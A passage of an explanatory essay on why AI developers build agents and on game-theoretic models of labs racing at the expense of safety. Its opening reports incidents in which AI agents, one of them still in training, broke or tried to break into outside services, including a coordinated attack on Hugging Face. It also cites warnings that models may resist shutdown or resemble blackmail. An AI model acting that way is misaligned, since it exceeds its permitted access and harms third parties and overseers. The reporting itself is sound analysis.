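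The number of known cases is also a bad guide to how often this happens. Anthropic counted successful break-ins and found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI counted attempts and found them in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. Most of Anthropic's tests were designed to have no internet access, whereas AISI gave its agents the internet. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look, months after the first case occurred. Other developers may have similar incidents in records that nobody has searched.

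The damage at Hugging Face was limited partly because the agents had narrow aims. They were looking for information about a test, found little, and had begun to pursue it less. Luck also played a part. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down, but does not know why. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the following day, and OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

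## Why do developers turn chatbots into agents?

A company that sold only chatbots would spare its customers accidents like these, but that protection would end once the company, a customer or a rival added tools to the same model. Chatbots may also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes chatbots that can plan as an "accelerant", because the first people to build serious agents will get all that planning ability at once. One remedy the essay considers is to speed up research on agents and slow down work on chatbots that plan, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. That would be risky, because early agents that sold well would attract money for stronger ones.

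In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen makes the best-known argument that chatbots will become agents. He uses "tool" much as Karnofsky did, to mean a system that informs people and leaves them to act. He argues that agents are worth more economically because they don't wait for people, and that systems become more capable when they choose their own actions and data.

### The cost of waiting for people

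The economic part rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, then:

*overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)*

If a person causes a fraction *h* of a system's delay, a faster machine can speed up the whole system by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In Branwen's example, a person causes half the delay in a trading system, so a faster machine can at most double the system's speed.

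Suppose a model takes 54 minutes to do a job and a person takes another 6 minutes to check it. Removing the check would save 10% of the time. If a new model works ten times faster, the job takes 11.4 minutes in total, and the check is more than half of that. At a hundred times faster, the check is 92% of the total. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as models get faster, even though the check still takes 6 minutes.

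The person may also stop contributing anything useful. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the human's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Drivers who follow satellite navigation lose the skill they need to notice a bad route.

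Anthropic's own use of agents shows how reading their output can become a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled. In response, employees have built tools to monitor the agents, but this is less thorough supervision than reading each answer before acting on it. Most companies probably use agents less than Anthropic, which sells them and hires people who like them.

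### Learning by acting

The first technical reason is that a system can often learn from fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 at which the answer to some question changes from no to yes. With random examples, it needs about 1,000 to find the point to within a thousandth. If it can choose each example, it can test the middle of the remaining range every time and needs only about 10. Real problems rarely allow such a large reduction, but Branwen cites many in which programs that choose their own examples need fewer of them.

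A system that chooses its own actions can learn skills that rarely appear in passively collected data. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess, sees the result and adjusts can learn to grip the cup. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that had never appeared in human games.

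Branwen also argues that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. He acknowledges that this assumes enough training for the agent to learn when not to act, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that learning this is the hard part.

Language models have only partly confirmed the technical side of Branwen's argument. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, acquired a wide range of abilities by predicting existing text, without selecting its own training data. Branwen was struck by how well it could imitate agents. Developers have since added a great deal of training by trial and error, and some of the data selection he predicted. Anthropic says that Claude increasingly runs experiments, produces and processes training data, and automates evaluations, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value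 exceeds monthly employee costs*, and describes a feedback loop in which each version helps to build the next. A company's description of its methods cannot show how much of the improvement came from them and how much from additional computing power.

Developers can train a system by letting it act, then sell a version that only gives advice. AlphaGo, for example, could have just shown its best move to a human player. The technical benefit of learning by acting is therefore a weaker reason to sell agents than to use them in the laboratory. Keeping agents in the laboratory would not remove the risk, though, because the OpenAI agent that tried to break into a shared service to finish a spreadsheet was still in training.

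### A short program and a trained model

A very short program can turn a chatbot into an agent by running it in a loop. In spring 2023, amateurs wrote such programs for OpenAI's models without OpenAI's help. Auto-GPT, a free program by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, prompted GPT-4 to split a goal into steps, carried out the web searches and file writing in GPT-4's output, and returned the results to it for the next step. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, managed a list of tasks with little more than a hundred lines of code. Somebody soon gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. It got no further than searching for powerful weapons and posting on Twitter.

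These agents were much better at starting tasks than finishing them. They often repeated themselves, lost track of the goal and ran up bills. Today's coding agents use the same basic loop, but developers have trained the models to work in it. Claude Code, which Anthropic first released as a preview in February 2025, plans, writes, tests and corrects software. Claude Cowork, its counterpart for office work, followed in January 2026.

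In September 2026, Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its ordinary chatbot, so that a user can go from a simple question to a long task in one conversation (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). By November, Claude could join video calls as a visible participant (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools*).

A developer therefore can't keep its model a chatbot just by leaving out the tools, because any programmer who can send the model text and receive its replies can supply the loop. To prevent that, the developer would have to confine the model to the company's own chat window and watch for software posing as a human user. It would then lose the customers who build products on the model.

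### What customers pay for

Anthropic's prospectus for its sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shows that revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic attributes the growth partly to products for complex tasks, including Claude Code and Cowork, as The Tribune reports in *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*.

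It is less clear how much of the money comes from agents. In December 2025, Anthropic put Claude Code's sales at an annual rate of more than $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, later gave a figure of $2.5 billion. We can't calculate agents' share of current revenue from either figure, because the company has grown so fast since. Both figures also leave out revenue from customers who build their own agents and pay for the underlying model.

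The way Anthropic charges gives it a reason to favour agents. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use the models, and a long task uses far more than a reply. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens to the record and that the model processes the whole record again at every step. Over 50 steps it will process:

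*1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens*

A single chat reply as long as one step of the agent's task would take 1,000 tokens. Developers usually charge less for text the model has already processed, so the task won't cost 1,275 times as much as the reply, but it can still bring in as much revenue as hundreds of replies.

Large customers account for most of this use. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* reports that customers spending at least $100,000 a year brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have reached that level. These figures show how widely big firms buy Claude, but not how many run agents at scale, since a large company could spend $100,000 on chat alone.

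More direct evidence comes from software teams, whose spending on coding agents has risen tenfold since the start of 2026, to about 2% of engineering costs, according to Jellyfish figures in DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Claude Code harcamalarının getirisini ölçecek*. Claude Code and other tools built on Anthropic's models produced almost a third of the code changes submitted for review. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering teams, so its customers may be keener on coding agents than most teams.

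Office work lags well behind coding. Rijo reports that people who use Claude's business version for something other than coding account for less than $75 a month each on average. Anthropic told investors that Cowork's adoption had outpaced Claude Code's at the same age, but Cabot Wealth's investment newsletter analysis, *Anthropic’s S-1*, finds the prospectus's customer stories impressive only in software, security and the life sciences. Programmers can quickly test whether an agent's code works, but lawyers and marketing managers have no equally quick check, which may be part of the reason they delegate less.

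### Agents that help build the next model

Developers are also among the heaviest users of their own agents. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Rai. Since April, the company's monthly internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares. List prices overstate what the computing costs Anthropic, and the volume of code doesn't measure its quality. But a company short of computing power is unlikely to divert so much of it from paying customers unless it expects a return.

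People and agents still share most of this work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development and collaborates on about 90%. More than 30,000 agents work on research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's staff also use coding agents.

Developers have a reason to build agents for their own use, whatever their customers want. A company could sell only a chatbot and still use agents to write its software and run its experiments. Without agents, it would probably develop its chatbot more slowly than rivals that had thousands of them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

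### The business case for limited tools

Branwen expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are much worse than tools, but he concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop their adoption. Drexler expects more from limited products, such as the translation service he describes. A hospital may want software to give a second opinion on a scan but not to order an operation.

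For other jobs the answer depends on the price of a mistake. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a person 10 minutes and costs $10, and that the check catches every error. Dropping it pays only if:

*chance of an error × cost of the error < $10*

With a 1% chance of an error, the buyer should drop the check when a mistake costs less than $1,000 and keep it when a mistake costs more. A company might let an agent book train tickets but not pay suppliers. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the threshold rises to $10,000, so better models will reduce the demand for supervision but not eliminate it. However, the buyer will count only the losses it expects to bear. Hugging Face bore most of the cost of the attack on it, and a company making this calculation would ignore such harm to others unless the law or its reputation forced it to pay.

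Concerns about liability may therefore do as much as concerns about reliability to keep people involved. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that models could "resist shutdown", conceal information and behave in ways "resembling blackmail", according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Companies list remote risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely these events are. But a customer's lawyers can also read the warning, and it may give them a reason to want people involved.

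Customers also seem to be watching costs. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of usage costs, and Anthropic is introducing shared budgets and reports that let managers compare spending with results. The company's revenue grew by 147% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 45% from the second to the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation. Thezvi instead attributes the slowdown to disappointing models and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, some of the revenue Anthropic might have gained went to another company's agents.

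None of these figures measures demand for autonomy, because a customer who spends less may be using a cheaper agent rather than supervising it more closely. How people work with agents is better evidence. Even at Anthropic, which has strong reasons to delegate, Claude leads only about a quarter of the research. Buyers have adopted agents faster than they have given up control over them, and for now there is a market for products that do the work but leave the important decisions to a person.

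### Can one developer stay with chatbots?

A single company is free to sell only chatbots, and Anthropic is better placed than most to do so. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. After the share sale, a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders could not simply order Anthropic to sell agents. Anthropic still sells them, and its founders evidently think it should.

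A developer that fell behind would quickly lose revenue. Models less than six months old produced over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Many of the customers using those models would have stayed with an older one if there had been nothing newer, but they could also have gone to a rival. Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion by 2045, about half of it by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. A company with those commitments can't easily abandon the products behind much of its growth.

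*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. If so, one company could not keep agents out of the world by abandoning its own, because customers who lost its coding agent would buy another company's. Stopping would still prevent some harm if the company's agents were the most capable or the least safe, or if rivals took months to catch up. It could also backfire if the customers moved to a developer with weaker safeguards.

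A single developer can choose what it sells. It can require human approval for dangerous actions where buyers value that, and it can build a non-agentic system, such as the Scientist AI, for customers who want advice. But keeping developers from turning the most capable models into agents would require an agreement among rivals or a law that binds them. That agreement or law would have to cover both the agents developers sell and those they use in their own research, which are much harder for outsiders to detect.

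## When does competition make it pay to neglect safety?

Competition can push a developer to sell agents without making it neglect their safety. A company gains from neglecting safety only if its better chance of winning outweighs the added danger, some of which may fall on others. Economists study such choices with games, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do.

Suppose that two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and that a disaster would destroy the prize for both. Each lab can be careful or hasty, and its expected payoff is:

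*payoff = 100 × chance of winning × chance of no disaster*

If both labs are careful, each wins half the time and the chance of disaster is 5%, so each can expect 47.5. If only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 20%, so the hasty lab can expect 64 and the careful one 16. If both are hasty, each again wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is 35%, so each can expect 32.5.

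A lab does better by choosing haste whatever its rival does. It gets 64 rather than 47.5 if the rival chooses care, and 32.5 rather than 16 if the rival chooses haste. Both labs therefore choose haste and get 32.5 each, although both would prefer the 47.5 they would get if they both chose care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual haste is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither lab would gain by changing its choice alone.

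The result changes if haste is more dangerous:

| Risk if one lab is hasty | Risk if both are | Both careful | One hasty, one careful | Both hasty | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 47.5 each | 64 and 16 | 32.5 each | Haste |
| 45% | 60% | 47.5 each | 44 and 11 | 20 each | The same as the rival's |
| 45% | 85% | 47.5 each | 44 and 11 | 7.5 each | Care |

If the risk of disaster is 45% when one lab is hasty and 60% when both are, there are two equilibria, one in which both labs are careful and one in which both are hasty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. A lab should be careful here only if it thinks there is more than a 72% chance that its rival will be careful too. If the risk when both are hasty is 85% instead, a lab does better by being careful even if its rival is hasty. Self-interest alone makes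 labs careful only when the danger is very large. Against a careful rival, a lab with these odds of winning would accept any risk of disaster up to about 41%.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, and each corresponds to a number in the game. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain a lot when both are careful (a payoff of 47.5), if a careful company loses little when its rival is hasty (16 or 11), if a hasty company gains little when its rival is careful (64 or 44), and if both do badly when both are hasty (32.5, 20 or 7.5). The fifth condition is trust. In the stag hunt, a company does better by being careful only if it is more than 72% sure that its rival will be careful too.

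People who say AI developers have no choice but to race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this view, arguing that its defenders overrate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own probability of doom and see how the payoffs change.

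Rival labs may also disagree about the risk. If one believes the figures in the top row of the table and the other believes those in the bottom row, the more optimistic lab will be hasty, the other will be careful, and the hasty lab will win 80% of the time. This kind of competition tends to favour whichever lab thinks the danger is smallest, even if that lab is wrong.

### Harm that falls on others

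So far the labs have counted only the loss of their own prize. An externality is the part of a harm that falls on others, so whoever causes it does not count it. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the car's buyers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that switches from care to haste while its rival stays careful gains 16.5, and the rival loses 31.5. If the rest of the world would also lose 1,000 in a disaster, the extra 15 percentage points of risk add an expected loss of 150 for people who have no say in the decision, but the lab would still switch.

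Removing the rival solves only part of this problem. A single lab with the same risks could expect a payoff of 95 from care and 80 from haste, so it would choose care as long as the extra testing and delay cost less than 15. But care would be worth 165 to the lab and the rest of the world together. If care cost 50, the lab would still choose haste, even though the total benefit of care would exceed its cost.

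Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the risk comes from the contest and how much from labs ignoring the danger they create for one another. The model has three labs and uses an illustrative scenario, not data from real labs. If development at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, ending the contest closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing labs and labs under a common rule. If the chance is 75%, it closes more than 90%. These shares assume that the contest is removed before labs start to account for the danger they create for one another. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap in the first case and 65% in the second. The common rule serves only the labs' joint interest, so harm to the public is an additional risk.

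### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

Many later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, and the team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down:

*score = capability − safety*

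The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

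Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows any capabilities, including its own. A small cut in safety would change the winner only if the two scores were very close, but it would add risk in every race the team was going to win anyway.

Now suppose both teams know both capabilities and one leads by 0.3. If the leader's safety is above 0.3, its rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety. With an enmity of 1, the rival would take almost any risk rather than lose. The leader therefore sets its safety at 0.3, the highest level at which a rival with no safety cannot overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 70%. A leader ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety without being overtaken. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

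In this example, information can only do harm. The ignorant teams were already completely safe, so a team that learns it is far ahead cannot become any safer, while teams that learn they are close cut their safety. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for a maximum capability of 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
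| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than haste. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

The weakest assumption is that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In a draft paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) instead assume that a better score only improves a team's odds of winning. They find that knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when a small lead greatly improves those odds. In less decisive races, knowing both is often safer, because rivals that find they are far apart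 have less reason to neglect safety. The draft also allows the loser's system to cause a disaster. Under that assumption, each side relies partly on the other's safety work and does less of its own.

### Why more firms may mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of getting there first, while safety lowers the risk of doom, a catastrophe that strikes every firm whether or not it took part.

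If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. A simple contest, much cruder than the paper's model, shows one reason. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all firms' combined speed. If it has one equally fast rival, doubling its speed raises its chance from 1/2 to 2/3, an increase of a third. If it has nine, doubling its speed raises its chance from 1/10 to 2/11, an increase of 82%.

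Suppose doubling the firm's speed would also lower the chance of its AGI being safe, from 90% to 60%. With one rival, the firm's chance of winning with a safe AGI would fall from 45% to 40% if it sped up, so it would not. With nine rivals, that chance would rise from 9% to about 11%, so the firm would speed up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her school's website, that a firm races "because other firms are racing" and doom would affect it anyway. To see how this works, let safe AGI be worth 100 to the winner, let doom cost every firm 300, and put the chance of doom at 30%. The winner's expected value is:

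*0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20*

A firm with no rivals would not build AGI on these terms. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect a payoff of −90. If the firm joins, it would win half the time and could expect −55. Even if its entry raised the chance of doom to 35%, joining would still be better than staying out, with an expected payoff of −72.5.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model and calls these conditions the "suicide region". The result may explain why executives warn of catastrophe while their companies race to build AGI. But the executives may also believe that the risk is small, or that their own company would handle it more safely than a rival.

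Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number. When there are few firms and AGI is still worth having, extra resources make it safer because firms put some of them into safety. Above the critical number, they make it more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore delay AGI in a race between two or three firms but make it riskier when it arrived.

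The comparison between few firms and many holds total resources fixed. In practice, competition may attract new investment, some of which could pay for safety. A more serious weakness is that each firm divides its resources only once, so it can't respond to what a rival does, as real companies can.

### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm does not get ahead of safety knowledge. Once it does, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike and end their profits for good. Until a disaster strikes, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink, by less, as its rival's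 grows.

The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by developing no faster than safety advances. Suppose a year of full-speed development adds 20% to a firm's profits, a year of it by the firm's rival takes away 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace. Both firms therefore prefer that they both race if the hazard from racing is lower than the extra 5 percentage points or so a year.

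A leading firm whose rival will race regardless has more to lose by slowing down. It would give up half of the growth that comes from its own development, or about 10 points a year. It will slow down alone only if the hazard is higher than that.

If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, these two comparisons give three ranges. In the formulas, *g* is the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed, *α* is the gain from a firm's own development, and *β* is the loss from its rival's development.

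| Hazard per year in the example | General condition | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Between the two limits | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pace; constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

A hazard of 4% a year is in the lowest range, but it adds up to a 33% chance of disaster over ten years. The firms would still rather race than pace, even if they could make a binding agreement. The reason is again the externality, since a disaster would cost them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted harm to society would be more willing to pace.

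The middle range resembles the stag hunt. Slowing down lets a leader's rival catch up, so it makes sense only if the rival will then slow down too. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows down earns about 1.5% more by racing immediately than by waiting for the rival to catch up. If safety has fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing even at hazard levels that could otherwise make slowing down worthwhile, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

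Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a developer may use a new model internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do. In the example above, a six-month delay lets a firm that secretly races gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. Below that range, pacing fails however short the delay is, and above it, pacing can last with a delay of any length.

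Knowing about a rival's progress reduces the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model but increases it in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to see how much safety they have to give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can threaten to race if a rival speeds up, and the threat works only if they can see the rival doing it. Frontier developers can respond to one another over months or years, so the case for openness is stronger than the case for secrecy, unless the race is close to a decisive finish.

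This model's weakest assumption is that safety advances at a fixed rate. Neither firm can speed it up by hiring researchers or slow it down by dismissing them, so the model explains when firms will develop AI too fast, but not when they will cut their safety budgets. The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard. In the example, the upper limit of the middle range is only twice the lower limit, and experts disagree about the hazard by far more than that.

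### What could make care pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains exactly 16.5 more from haste than from care, whatever its rival does. Anything that reduced the gain from haste by more than 16.5 would make care the better choice.

The winner may not take the whole prize. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a rival product four months later. They add that AI products have few network effects (advantages a service gains from having many users), so the first company has little to keep its customers from leaving. They are mainly disputing the idea of a race between the United States and China, but this argument also applies to companies.

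If the loser gets more than about 34 of the 100, being careful is always the better strategy in the game. Companies could also share the prize on purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by having every firm promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If two firms with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, their effective enmity falls to 0.5. When both firms know each other's capabilities, this lowers the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%. But the promise has to be credible, and the winner might be powerful enough to break it.

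Leaks can also remove the motive to race. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every finding slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together, because none of them can get ahead. Real leaks take time, though, and OnlyCFO's figures on how much Anthropic earns from its newest models suggest that even a few months' lead can be very profitable. Customers who can switch easily make any lead less secure, but they also leave quickly when a company falls behind.

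Arbel and Tokson's other main objection is that AI development has no finish line. If the labs compete for a new prize every year, a hasty lab must consider how its rival will behave next year. Suppose each lab values next year's prize at 90% of this year's and will be hasty for good once the other has been. As long as no disaster ends the game, lasting mutual care is worth about 328 to each lab, while a lab that is hasty first can expect about 120.

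Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual haste is still an equilibrium. Cooperation also requires each lab to notice when the other has been hasty. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in an endless race still have a reason to hurry to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small. The race could also end, if AI systems that improve themselves let one company pull permanently ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish, and computing hardware and electricity would still be scarce.

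Customers may reward careful labs directly. If customers' distrust reduced a hasty lab's chance of beating a careful one from 80% to below 59%, the lab would no longer gain by rushing. Askell and colleagues note that this depends on buyers knowing how safe a product is, and few buyers can judge a complex model. Buyers also consider mainly their own losses. An employer has good reason to pay for an agent that doesn't leak its files, but much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe, because its purchase hardly changes the probability of one.

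The law can make companies pay for harm to others. Suppose that haste brings a 20% chance of a smaller accident that care would prevent. Damages would have to exceed 82.5 to make care worthwhile, because 20% of 82.5 is 16.5, the gain from haste. A lab with assets of only 50 would face an expected cost of at most 10, so it would still be hasty. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate accidents, but insurers might be unable to cover the largest ones, and after an extreme catastrophe there might be no court to award damages.

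*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability would reduce even existential risk. The same alignment failure could cause either a moderate accident or an extreme one, and a company can't tell beforehand which it will be. Precautions it takes for fear of being sued over a moderate accident would therefore also reduce the risk of an extreme one. The argument is weaker for dangers that don't cause smaller accidents first, such as a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control.

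The risk of damage to its reputation can deter a company from rushing, even without lawsuits, provided that people learn which company was careless. But an accident may also bring stricter regulation for the whole industry, and the careless company bears only part of that cost. Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies bear much of the cost of failure. For example, a company gains nothing by skipping trials if it needs a regulator's approval to sell the drug.

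Companies also have motives besides profit. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, expect these to push almost entirely towards care. That seems too hopeful, because a lab that considers its rivals reckless has an unselfish reason to develop the technology first. They acknowledge in a footnote that a company might release a system it considers worse than no system at all if it expected a rival's to be even worse.

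Finally, some safety work makes development faster or the product better. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Askell and colleagues need to assume only that safety work adds less speed than other uses of the money. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company in a hurry will still do it. But testing whether the model would sabotage research when it thinks nobody is watching adds little that a customer would notice.

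Competition may therefore change which safety work developers do, as well as how much. That could be one reason GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's office tests but worse in AISI's simulation, though the model's greater skill at hacking also contributed.

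## Do people and firms take more risk when they compete?

Game theory can show when developers would gain by rushing, but real people and firms may not respond to incentives as the players in its models do. To measure the effect of competition, researchers need to compare similar people or firms that face different levels of it. They can't do this with AI companies' records, because every leading developer has strong rivals. They can get closer to such a comparison with laboratory games and data from other industries.

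In earlier contest experiments, people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. Few of those contests resembled a technology race, in which a risky move also advances the player and the danger builds up over many rounds.

### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them in a race to develop a technology, with each player running a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5. The unsafe move also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival moved safely and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival moved unsafely.

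The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

*chance of a setback = cap × share of unsafe moves*

The cap was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Under the 60% cap, a winner who had moved unsafely in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback. The table below shows the expected points per player in a nine-round race, calculated from the rules. The last column shows what players did from the second round on.

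| Cap | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against an always-safe rival | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to be safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their unsafe moves. But players moved unsafely just as often under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict their unsafe moves.

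The payoffs may partly explain why the cap mattered so little. A single unsafe move beats a rival who always plays safe, and raises a player's expected points from 59 to about 100 under either cap. The cap matters much more to players who move unsafely again and again. But many players moved unsafely that often, and a winner who was unsafe 56% of the time under the 90% cap had about an even chance of losing everything.

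The researchers added the version with the 10% cap after seeing the first results. Players were less careful in it, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after accounting for their backgrounds and the link between the two members of each pair. The three versions also ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players under the 10% cap and 23% under the 60% cap. Under the 10% cap, two reckless players also do slightly better than two careful ones, so being reckless is hardly a mistake there.

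### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. The strongest predictor of an unsafe move was that the rival had just made one. In the fullest analysis, a player who would move unsafely 50% of the time after a rival's safe move would do so about 65% of the time after an unsafe one.

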